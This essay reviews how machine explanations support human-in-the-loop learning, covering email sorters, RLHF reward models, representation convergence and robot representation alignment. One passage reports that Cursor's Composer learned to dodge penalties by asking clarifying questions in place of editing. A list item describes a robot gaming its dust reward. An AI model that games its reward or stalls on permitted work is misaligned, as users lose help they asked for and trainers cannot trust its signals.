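# Designing machine explanations that fit human understanding in human-in-the-loop learning

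## How people teach learning machines

In human-in-the-loop learning, people help train a machine-learning model by responding to what it does during training, and their responses change the model. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, engineers collect a large set of examples, each with its correct answer (a *label*, such as "work" or "personal" for an email), fit a model to them and release the result. A person's response in human-in-the-loop learning is often just another label, but it can also correct the model's reason for an answer, which requires showing the person a reason they can follow. A *machine explanation* is anything a system shows to explain why it made a prediction or asked a question. Researchers in machine learning, human-computer interaction and robotics have worked for more than twenty years on how to present such reasons and questions so that people who know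 nothing about the model's internal workings can act on them.

### One turn of the loop

An email sorter can illustrate the whole cycle. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a personal message about baseball from a colleague at work. Suppose the sorter is a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word has appeared in messages of each kind and combines the counts into a probability. It files the baseball message under "work" and displays the words that most influenced the result, such as the colleague's name and "team". If the probability had been close to one half, the sorter might instead have displayed a *query*, a question whose answer it can learn from, such as "Is this message work or personal?"

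If the person answers "personal", the sorter adds the message to its personal tally, and every word in it, "Thursday" as well as "inning", counts slightly more toward that category. If they instead say that "team" should count for less, only that weight changes. EluciDebug, an early email sorter of this kind, accepts such adjustments to single words. The sorter then goes through the inbox again, and the person looks at the result. The baseball message has moved, but an invitation to a team meeting may have moved with it, which the person can then correct.

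During that second look, people form a *mental model*, a working idea of how the system behaves, which they use to predict and correct it. This is hard to do. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which people adjusted word weights in a text classifier after asking it why it had chosen one category over another. Most made the classifier significantly more accurate, but they had trouble choosing from thousands of words and understanding why a change to one word altered predictions for seemingly unrelated messages.

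The speed of model updates also matters. Amershi and colleagues characterise interactive machine learning by rapid, focused and incremental updates, meaning that the model changes immediately, in one respect, and by a small amount. They contrast this with a project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures for biochemists. When the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together, the practitioners retuned the algorithm and met with them again to discuss the new grouping. When a model changes in many ways between meetings, it is hard to tell which comment caused which change.

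### Who chooses the lessons

Different people, or the machine, can control the learning loop. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) sorts the main approaches by who controls it.

In *active learning*, the algorithm selects examples from an unlabelled pool and asks a person to label them. It chooses those whose labels are likely to improve the model most, commonly the ones it is least certain about. An active email sorter would skip the obvious newsletters and ask about a message it rates as 51 per cent likely to be one. This can cut the number of labels a model needs, and it has worked well for classifying text and recognising objects, where developers often pay people to answer over long periods. But the person sees little besides a stream of questions, and in a robot-teaching study that Amershi and colleagues report, some participants said they lost track of what they were teaching.

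In *interactive machine learning*, a person steers the learning by deciding which mistakes deserve attention. Besides labeling data, they can correct a prediction, reweight a word or undo an earlier change. In practice, the term overlaps with active learning. Teso and colleagues treat active learning as the best-known kind of interactive machine learning, while the dissertation *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the phrase for algorithms that use past observations to choose what data to gather next. Explanations matter most in the first sense, where a person watches and steers.

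In *machine teaching*, a domain expert has control and plans the lessons. In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) define research in this field as work to make the teacher more productive, whereas machine-learning research improves the learner. Their example is a teacher building a classifier for web pages about gardening, who labels pages about botanical gardens as gardening and later decides that they don't belong. With plain labels, the teacher has to relabel every such page. A teacher who had split "gardening" into sub-concepts from the start, with botanical gardens as one of them, could move the whole group in a single step. The split helps the teacher, whose idea of the category was still changing during labelling, but not the learning algorithm.

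Simard and colleagues want the teacher to need no knowledge of learning algorithms, much as a programmer can write in a high-level language without knowing how the processor works. They accept that this lowers performance somewhat, since an expert who tunes the algorithm by hand will always do better on a given target.

### From paintbrushes to robots

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into human-computer interaction with *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), which presented Crayons, a program for making camera-based interfaces. The user paints a few strokes on a picture to mark some pixels as skin and others as background. Crayons trains a classifier and colours in the rest of the picture, and the user paints again wherever the colouring is wrong. Knox's course slides, also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce passages from the paper in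 which one user reaches a working skin detector in three rounds. Twenty images held over a million pixels, but users supplied only around 100,000 examples because they painted only what needed correcting. This process depended on fast training, since users could not wait through the training runs of several days that were acceptable in classical machine learning.

By 2014 enough such systems existed for Amershi and colleagues to review studies of how people behave with them. They found that people wanted to do more than supply labels. In one study, researchers showed participants paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and let them respond however they liked. The roughly 500 responses included suggestions to add features, reweight existing ones, and change what the system extracted from the text.

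Human-in-the-loop learning is now used on far larger models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. According to Cursor, most providers of language models instead train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward instead of a correct answer. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

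In that work, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Training pushed the model towards asking clarifying questions whenever an edit looked risky, and the rate of editing fell steeply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. A person reading one of those questions could not have told whether the model lacked the information or was avoiding a penalty.

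Robots learn from people in a similar loop. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model that turns camera images and a written command into movements. The model first learns from human demonstrations. Then the robot tries the task, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to show how to recover from a mistake. A separate network, trained on these outcomes, estimates how close the robot is to finishing, and the training procedure uses these estimates to tag each action as better or worse than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours.

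Neither recipe includes a step in which a person corrects the model's reasons. Composer's users aren't trying to teach, either. The definition in Knox's slides requires a person to give input intentionally, in the role of a teacher, and a programmer who deletes a bad suggestion only wants working code. People do give reasons when they refine a language model's instructions, but this doesn't change the model itself. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) presents a workflow in which people write down why an output failed, and their explanations are then used to revise the prompt and improve the set of test cases.

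### Four ways to explain a loan decision

Teso and colleagues distinguish four kinds of reasons that a system may show, and illustrate them all with loan requests. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan for a 30-year-old engineer who earns 60,000 a year.

A *feature attribution* (Teso and colleagues say "input attribution") scores how much each part of the application contributed to the model's answer. Salary might contribute a great deal, job somewhat and age hardly at all. Some methods measure how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in each input. Others, such as LIME, generate many random variants of the application, collect the model's answers and fit a simple model to them, so the scores can be imprecise because they depend on the sample. If a loan officer says that job should not matter, the training procedure can penalise the model for relying on it. This is the idea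 behind *explanatory interactive learning*, in which people correct the model's explanations as well as its answers.

An *example attribution* identifies the past cases that most influenced a decision. For example, it might show that the model approved a loan because the application resembles one that the bank approved before. The direct way to find these cases is to delete each one from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether the decision changes. That takes too long for a large model, so researchers use approximations. If the earlier approval was a mistake, the loan officer can relabel it.

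A *rule* states a condition, such as "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24". Unlike an attribution, which concerns one applicant, a rule like this describes how the model treats applicants in general. The officer can edit it by raising the age or deleting a clause about gender, and one edit can change many decisions in ways the officer can foresee. But a short list of rules only approximates a complicated model. Covering more of the model's behaviour takes more rules for narrower groups of people, and eventually the list becomes too long to read.

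A *concept attribution* explains the decision through properties that the application form doesn't contain, such as whether the applicant counts as "a professional". Models that support this kind of explanation first compute concept values c₁(x), …, cₖ(x) from the raw application x, and then compute the decision y = f(c₁(x), …, cₖ(x)) from those values alone. The officer can object to either step, by saying that this applicant is not a professional or that being one should carry less weight.

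Concepts can resolve ambiguities in attributions. Teso and colleagues point out that if an attribution highlights a red sports car in a photograph, the viewer still can't tell whether the model responded to a car, a sports car or the colour red. But someone has to supply the list of concepts and tie each one to the data, which they regard as the main difficulty with this approach.

### Representations and concepts

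The difficulty comes from how models encode their inputs. A *representation* is the set of quantities a person or machine uses to encode a situation before judging it. The naive Bayes email sorter uses word counts, each of which has an obvious name. Crayons described each pixel with more than 150 quantities, which its designers deliberately hid from users. A neural network learns its own quantities during training.

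Those quantities usually have no human name, because training rewards only correct answers and many different encodings can produce the same answers. For example, a toy version of the loan model might score applicants by 2s + a, where s is salary in thousands and a is age. The engineer gets 2 × 60 + 30 = 150. Another model might store p = s + a and q = s − a, and score by 1.5p + 0.5q. For the engineer, p is 90 and q is 30, so the score is 135 + 15 = 150. The two models agree on every possible applicant, so no test of their answers could distinguish them. But a loan officer can discuss salary and age, and has no word for salary plus age. A large network has thousands of internal quantities or more, and nothing in ordinary training favours the ones that people could name.

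A *concept* is a property that sorts situations into kinds, such as "professional" or "gardening page". Either the person or the machine may have a concept that the other lacks. Even when both have a concept with the same name, they may draw its boundary in different places. When people name what a machine has already learned, they are partly guessing. For example, FIND, a debugging tool that Teso and colleagues describe, shows a cloud of typical words for each quantity that a text model has learned. The user has to decide from the cloud what the quantity stands for, and can switch off irrelevant quantities.

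### Who adapts to whom

When a person's concepts don't match the machine's representation, sometimes the person adapts rather than the machine. Amershi and colleagues describe students who used a program called Wekinator to build gesture-controlled musical instruments. The students learned to give cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to suit what the program could learn. A professional cellist who was training Wekinator to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

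There are four main views on whether people or machines should adapt to the other. The first is that neither has to learn the other's terms, because people can simply judge cases and the machine can learn its own representation from those labels and examples. The second is that the machine should put its questions and reasons in concepts the person already has. The third is that people should learn the machine's concepts, with new words for those that have no name. The fourth is that both should revise their concepts until they can correct each other.

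## The view that labels and examples are enough

Judging a case is usually easier than explaining the judgment. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, describe a robot arm that picks up bags of potato chips by squeezing the middle, which can crush the contents. The user wants it to hold the bag by the edges. After watching two attempts on video, the user can pick the better one without knowing how the robot encodes a camera image or being able to name what was wrong with the grip. On the first of the four views, a learning system needs to ask people only for labels, choices between alternatives, or demonstrations of the task.

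Answers like these need no vocabulary shared with the machine, so almost anyone can supply them, and some people do so without being asked. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites where readers vote answers up or down. Each comparison pairs two answers to the same question that have different vote totals. Voters didn't have to explain what made an answer good, or know that a model would learn from their votes. Correcting a machine's reasons is harder, as the people who adjusted word weights in Amershi and colleagues' review found.

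### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons are central to training language models to give answers that people like. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three stages of the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Next, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers use the choices to fit a *reward model*, a second network that scores any answer with a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

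The second stage treats each choice as a noisy sign of a difference in score. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by 1 point, and 95 per cent when A leads by 3.

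Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's choices as probable as possible. Each comparison has a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose. Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If they chose B, it is 1.31, and the next update pushes the two scores together much more strongly than it would have pushed them apart if the person had chosen A.

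Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 doesn't mean that an answer is good. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the reward model as a proxy, not a measuring device. The formula also leaves out the reason for a choice, so someone who picks A because it is correct supplies the same data as someone who picks it because it is polite.

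A modest number of well-chosen comparisons can be enough to train a model well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with nine billion parameters in two ways. The ordinary method gathers all the comparisons before training. Their method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, and uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to decide which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the ordinary method's performance with 200,000. They extrapolate that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with the ordinary one. A larger reward model, fitted to real human feedback, chose between the answers, so the experiment doesn't test the method with people, who get tired or change their minds.

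More comparisons don't always help. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers trained reward models on almost all the popular public preference datasets, separately and together, and none did better than a model trained on a mixture the team had curated. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models on more forum votes, the models became steadily better at catching answers that contained planted errors or that read well but missed the question, but did not steadily improve at predicting the subjective preferences of human or AI judges.

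Even simple choices take a long time to collect when training robots. Tian and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task, because the robot has to carry out every attempt that people rank. They cut the number of human rankings fivefold by first using them to adjust the robot's vision, so that it treats two videos as similar when the user would rate them alike. This is a point in favour of the view, because the method adapted the robot's representation to the user with rankings alone.

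### Will machines come to share human concepts anyway?

A choice shows which answer a person prefers, but not which concept lies behind the preference. This would matter less if large models ended up with human concepts anyway, because a few choices could then point to the right one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) call the idea that models will come to share our concepts the "automatic convergence" argument, and reject it. According to the argument, the overlap between human and machine understanding has grown quickly, as models have gone from barely writing a coherent paragraph to writing good poetry and code, and the remaining gap will eventually close if larger models and more data keep extending the overlap.

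Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks encoded images in similar ways, while the weak ones differed from each other. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's representation and the ten nearest captions in the language model's, then counted how many of these pictures and captions were paired with each other. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, although neither kind had learned from the other's data.

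Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. Every extra task rules out some of the representations that were good enough for the earlier tasks. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best of those that remain. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should draw different networks to the same one.

But the agreement they measured was low, reaching only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On average, fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, against about one in a hundred by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common similarity measures rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. They shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions to estimate the score expected by chance. After they corrected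 for it, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then tested the neighbour comparison on 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models match a car with another car because there is little else to choose from. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The two models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Shared categories may be enough for telling horses from cows, but a user who cares about how a robot grips a bag needs finer distinctions.

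All of this concerns agreement between machines, but teaching depends on agreement with people. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) showed people and vision models three pictures and asked which was the odd one out. When the pictures came from very different categories, standard models matched the majority human answer 36 to 57 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and people agreed with each other 62 per cent of the time. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit, which have similar textures and colours. The researchers then trained a teacher model on human odd-one-out choices, used it to label many more sets of pictures, and trained the other models on those labels. Agreement rose to between 66 and 69 per cent. The models had not learned the human categories from their original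 training, but simple human choices were enough to teach them many of those categories.

The results for language models are mixed in a similar way. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models which of two things is more like a third. Larger models tended to organise the things more as people do (a correlation of 0.45), but size explained nothing further once the analysis included how developers had built and trained each model. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests carried out well. That result favours teaching by example over relying on larger models. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had people and five older models, from GPT-3.5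 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 words on ten qualities. The larger models came closer to the human ratings on every quality except emotion and animacy (how alive a thing is).

A model can make choices similar to people's without having similar internal representations. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that larger language models agreed more often with people's choices about which words are alike, but the match between the models' internal representations and human judgments did not depend on model size.

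Hewitt and colleagues dispute the convergence argument, saying that the gap seemed to narrow only while machines were catching up with people. They predict that adversarial examples will persist. These are inputs with a change that means nothing to a person but drastically alters the output, such as one meaningless word added to a prompt. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game where its 37th move surprised experts. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move relied on a pattern no human player had thought of. More such patterns should appear as machines surpass people in more fields.

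Vision research offers some support for this. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared the parts of a picture that people consider important for recognising an object with those that influence a model's answer. The match improved as models became more accurate, but fell sharply among the most accurate ones.

A machine can have concepts that people lack and still have all of theirs, so superhuman concepts don't refute the view that labels are enough. But people's comparisons can mislead where the machine is better at the task than the person judging. Someone comparing AlphaGo's move with a conventional one, for example, might well have chosen the conventional one. Also, the more concepts a machine has, the more rules it can find that fit the same labels.

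### Two rules that fit every label

Suppose someone labels 100 photos, 50 with a horse and 50 without. The horse photos all come from one photographer, who stamps a watermark in the corner, and the other photos have no watermark. A classifier could score 100 per cent on these photos by recognising either the horse's shape or the watermark. The watermark is a *confound*, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it.

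Another thousand labels from the same source would fit both rules equally well. Letting the machine choose which photos to ask about wouldn't help, because the rules agree on every photo in the collection. On new photos of horses without the watermark, however, the first rule finds every horse and the second finds none. Comparisons have the same weakness as labels. If people always happened to prefer the longer of two answers, a reward model that scored length would fit their choices as well as one that scored quality.

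The labels fit both rules, so something else has to determine which one the model learns, and the result may be the wrong one. A preference for simple solutions could well favour the watermark, because it is the same few marks in the same place each time, while horses vary in colour and pose. Automatic convergence doesn't solve this either, because a large model may have an excellent concept of a horse but will also have one of a watermark. Linsley and colleagues report that vision transformers, a common type of image model, often rely on watermarks and backgrounds, whereas people look at the object.

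Defenders of labels can answer that the fault lies in the photos. A single horse photo without a watermark contradicts the watermark rule, and a sufficiently varied collection would contain many. Huh and colleagues' argument about extra tasks applies here too, since each new kind of data rules out some of the shortcuts that worked before. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when their reward models became more neutral about style, including the length of an answer, as they learned from more forum votes. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained vision models on odd-one-out choices, which made the models up to 9.5 percentage points more accurate on photos selected because models tend to get them wrong.

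How much variety is enough depends on how often the confound fails. If one photo in a thousand shows an unmarked horse, a sample of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of including one, and a sample of 3,000 about 95 per cent. Even then, the watermark rule is right on 99.9 per cent of the photos, so dropping it would barely reduce the training error. If the source contains no unmarked horses, no sample from it will include one, however large.

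Varied data is therefore easiest to get when examples are cheap to collect and come from many unrelated sources, as photos of horses and forum answers do. It is harder to get in robotics, where slow and expensive hardware limits the amount and diversity of data, as Huh and colleagues note. They also concede that a system built for one narrow purpose may keep its shortcuts, because it never has to perform other tasks on which they would fail. Large amounts of data also don't guarantee that models will use the same features as people. Linsley and colleagues found the most accurate vision models moving away from those features, even though many had trained on internet-scale collections.

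A smaller collection can work if someone knows what to vary. A person who has noticed the watermark can add unmarked horses, or paste the mark onto pictures of cows, and go back to giving only labels. But they have no reason to look for the watermark in the original photos, since the classifier gets all of them right. To notice it, they would need to see what the classifier's answers depend on, which is the starting point for methods that let people correct explanations.

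## The view that the machine should use the person's terms

On the second of the four views, the machine should explain its reasons and ask its questions in concepts the person already has. Someone can object to a classifier's reliance on a watermark if the explanation shows them something they recognise as a watermark. Even an accurate printout of the network's internal quantities would not help them. Roboticists have argued for this view most explicitly, because people can rarely give a robot enough examples to make up for a poor representation.

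### How a robot learns the wrong goal

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot carrying a mug of coffee. The person wants the mug upright and well away from their laptop.

The argument begins with the premise that people decide whether the robot has done well. A robot that moved efficiently has still failed if its owner finds coffee on the keyboard.

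The next premise is that people make this judgment in their own representation. Bobu and colleagues draw on findings in neuroscience and cognitive psychology that people attend to what matters for a task and ignore much of the rest. Someone watching the arm approves or disapproves based on roughly how far the mug is tilting and how close it is to the laptop, without following the angle of each joint.

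The robot, however, interprets the person's reactions through a different representation. Suppose it encodes tilt but not distance from the laptop, and the person pushes its arm away from the laptop. The robot searches for a goal that explains the push, but it can only consider goals about tilt. If the push happened to leave the mug more level, the robot will infer that the person wants a level mug, and may later carry a level one over the laptop. Copying the person's movements has the same weakness, since those movements depend on a distance that the robot doesn't encode.

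The argument also depends on the premise that the two representations won't match by themselves. Bobu and colleagues support this premise by examining the alternatives. Raw camera images may contain everything the person cares about, but a robot that learns directly from them can need thousands of demonstrations for each task. A designer can write a short list of *features* (single quantities such as tilt), but will leave some out. A neural network can learn its own features, but these may be confounds.

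A defender of labels could accept everything except this last premise, whose truth depends largely on how much data there is. Bobu and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where feedback is scarce and hard to collect, as it usually is in robotics.

### Measuring the mismatch

Bobu and colleagues set out four desiderata for a robot's representation:

1. It should capture every aspect of the task that matters to the person. A cleaning robot rewarded only for the amount of dust it collects can dump the dust and sweep it up again, because its representation leaves out whether the floor stays clean.
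2. It should leave out irrelevant aspects, which can act as confounds.
3. It should take people little time and effort to teach.
4. It should make the system interpretable and explainable.

They turn the first three into a measure of alignment. Write φ_H for the person's representation and φ_R for the robot's, each a list of numbers describing the same situation. The alignment between them is

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

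The matrix F holds weights that turn the robot's numbers into estimates of the person's. The sum adds the squared errors of those estimates over all situations, and the measure uses the F that minimizes this total, the *recovery error*. The last term applies a penalty λ, which the designer chooses, for each feature the robot stores. Scores closer to zero are better.

F can only multiply and add. A more complicated translation might also recover the person's values, but fitting it could require a great many labels from the person, which would conflict with the third desideratum.

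Suppose the person cares about tilt and laptop distance, and the values of these in three situations are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A robot that encodes only tilt stores 0, 1 and 1. It recovers tilt exactly, but has to estimate distance by multiplying tilt by some weight b. Its estimates are 0, b and b, while the true values are 1, 0 and 1. The error is 1 + b² + (b − 1)², which is smallest when b is 0.5, and comes to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. With a penalty of 0.1 per feature, four possible robots score as follows:

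| What the robot encodes | Recovery error | Penalty | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 1.5 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Tilt and distance | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tilt, distance and an irrelevant feature | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Tilt plus distance, and tilt minus distance | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

In this example, missing a feature is much worse than having an extra one, but that depends on λ. If the penalty were above 1.5 per feature, the robot that ignores the laptop would score better than the one that encodes both features. The result also depends on which situations are chosen. If tilt and distance had been equal in all three, tilt alone would have recovered both, and a robot that dropped distance would have scored better. The formula avoids this by summing over every possible situation, but anyone who calculates it has only a sample, which can contain the same kind of confound as the horse photos.

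The robot in the last row scores as well as the one that stores tilt and distance separately, although few people have a concept of tilt plus distance. So a robot can score well without using human concepts internally, as long as its representation translates easily into them. To explain itself, the robot can show the person example situations labelled with its current estimates of tilt and distance, so the person can see where the estimates are wrong.

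Bobu and colleagues found few experiments that measure anything like this. In one, people taught a robot its features one at a time, and the resulting error was a third of that from raw observations. When the learned features were noisy, the advantage disappeared. In another, features learned from a mixture of human task data and automatic training exercises were up to 60 per cent better aligned than raw observations. Two of the three comparisons they review come from Bobu's own earlier work.

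The measure also assumes that the person has a settled representation for the robot to recover, but the teacher who changed their mind about botanical gardens while labelling gardening pages did not have one.

### Eight principles for explaining and correcting

Email sorting is an easier case than robotics, because a naive Bayes classifier already works with words. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) described the rules a system learns from its user as a kind of program. Correcting those rules is then debugging, and the person doing it needs to see why the program went wrong.

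In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) give the example of Alice, an engineer who wants messages from her colleague Bob to go into her "sports" folder if they mention hockey and her "project" folder if they concern their project. If she can only label messages, she has to file Bob's hockey message under "sports" and hope that the sorter learns from the topic and not from the sender. The hockey season may be over before she has labelled enough messages. If the sorter shows her the words it uses, she can add "hockey" herself.

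Teso and colleagues list eight principles from this work. The first four concern explanations and the rest concern corrections. EluciDebug, the prototype email sorter, applied them in these ways:

1. Be iterative. EluciDebug explains its prediction for each message the user selects, so that they can build up a mental model over many rounds.
2. Be sound, which means not describing the model as simpler than it is. EluciDebug shows both parts of the naive Bayes calculation: the words in the message and the number of messages already in each folder.
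3. Be complete. A separate panel lists every word the sorter can use, including words that don't appear in the selected message.
4. Don't overwhelm the user. The sorter starts with the ten most informative words, and its designers set 50 as the upper limit.
5. Be actionable. The word list doubles as a control panel, where the user can add or delete a word, or drag its bar up or down to change its importance.
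6. Be reversible. An undo button can take back any number of changes to the words.
7. Always honour feedback. Labels that the user gives later don't wash out an earlier adjustment to a word.
8. Show small changes. Arrows mark each rise or fall in the sorter's confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed.

The fourth principle addresses a problem from the earlier study of word weights, where people had trouble choosing among thousands of words. The seventh is based on a study of learning thermostats, whose owners stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect.

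A user can correct the sorter by changing how much a word counts. Suppose the work and personal folders are the same size, and a colleague writes to move a meeting because of a baseball game. The word "baseball" favours personal by 4 to 1, and "meeting" favours work by 3 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of 4 to 3 in favour of personal, or a probability of 57 per cent, so the sorter files the message there. The user sees the two words, decides "meeting" should count for more, and drags its bar up until the word favours work by 12 to 1. The odds of personal are now 4 to 12, or a probability of 25 per cent, so the sorter moves the message to the work folder.

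The bar is based on a count of imaginary occurrences. Naive Bayes usually adds one imaginary occurrence of every word to its real count in each folder, so that a new word doesn't produce a probability of zero. EluciDebug lets the user raise the imaginary count. When later labels increase the real count, the sorter increases the imaginary one in proportion, so the user's adjustment keeps its effect.

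The adjustment also affects every other message that contains "meeting". If that is the only word in a message from the sorter's vocabulary, the message goes from 75 to 92 per cent likely to be work.

The principles conflict on larger models. Kulesza and colleagues point out that a designer can explain a model with 10,000 features through the ten that matter most for each prediction, but the explanation is then incomplete. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes the explanation unsound. They suggest choosing a model that needs little simplification, as they did. In a 2022 survey of the field, Teso and colleagues found no general method that satisfied all eight principles.

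### Testing EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to teach the sorter to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The sorter began with five examples of each, and an unsorted folder held another 1,185 messages. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only label messages.

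People with the full program labelled 47 messages on average, against 182 in the group that could only label. They spent much of their effort on words instead, adding about 35, deleting 8 and adjusting 18. Their sorters ended with an average F1 score of 0.85, against 0.77 for the other group. (F1 combines the share of a sorter's positive answers that are correct with the share of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Each of their actions improved the score about twice as much as an action in the label-only group.

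The comparison wasn't quite even, because the sorters in the labels-only group always used ten words, while those in the full-program group ended up with about 36. The extra words probably don't explain the gap, since letting the software choose up to 50 words had given no improvement over ten. But when the researchers retrained both groups' sorters on every word in the labelled messages, the result reversed, with the labels-only group scoring 0.94 and the other group 0.87. The labels-only group had supplied almost four times as many labels, and it was never ahead when both groups had taken the same number of actions. So in this task corrections saved effort, but labels alone gave better results when people could supply enough of them.

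After the task, the participants saw a few training messages about swimming and tennis, and had to say how a sorter would classify twelve new ones and why. The researchers graded only the reasons. People who had used the full program scored 15.8 out of 24, and the others 10.4. Most of the difference came from words that happened to appear in the training messages but had no obvious link to either sport, where the scores were 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. A person needs this kind of understanding to suspect a watermark, because nothing about the subject would suggest it. However, the full-program group could also see a list of important words during the test, so some of their advantage may have come from reading it.

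Neither group understood the effect of folder size. The full program showed it in a bar chart beside every prediction, yet its users scored 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it, against 0.6 for the others. That difference could be due to chance. Kulesza and colleagues don't know whether the chart was unclear or people ignored it. One possible reason is that people expect words to indicate a message's topic, but have no everyday reason to think a fuller folder makes the next message more likely to belong there.

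The study compared the whole package with none of it, so it can't separate the benefit of seeing explanations from the benefit of being able to edit them. People who understood their sorter better tended to have a more accurate one, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

People can sometimes learn to teach a machine without any explanation, if its way of learning suits their intuitions. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) had 800 people teach an algorithm the borders on small three-coloured maps. Each person had eight clicks per map, and each click gave the algorithm the colour at that point. Half taught a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which gives every point the colour of the closest click, and half taught a decision tree, which divides the map using if-then rules. Nobody received an explanation of either method.

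Over twelve maps, people who could see their earlier clicks steadily improved relative to random clicking with the nearest-neighbour algorithm. With the decision tree, they beat random clicking from the start, but their lead didn't reliably grow. Seeing the earlier clicks also sped up people's improvement with nearest neighbours, but not with the tree. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that this is because the clicks themselves make up the nearest-neighbour model but are less directly connected to a set of rules. The result supports fitting the machine to the person through the choice of algorithm as well as the wording of its explanations. Both algorithms are very simple, though, and the experiment doesn't show what makes one algorithm more intuitive than another.

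### Which question does the explanation answer?

An explanation in familiar words can still answer the wrong question. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed work from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other, and argued that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

According to this work, people want *contrastive* explanations. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but a poor one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

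Miller applies this to an imaginary program that identifies small creatures from a table of their features. In the table, a beetle has six legs, two compound eyes, two wings and no stinger. A full explanation of why the program called something a beetle would have to mention all of these. Someone who expected a spider only needs to hear that it has six legs rather than eight. Flies also have six legs, and in the table they differ from beetles only in the number of eyes, so the answer to someone who expected a fly should be about eyes.

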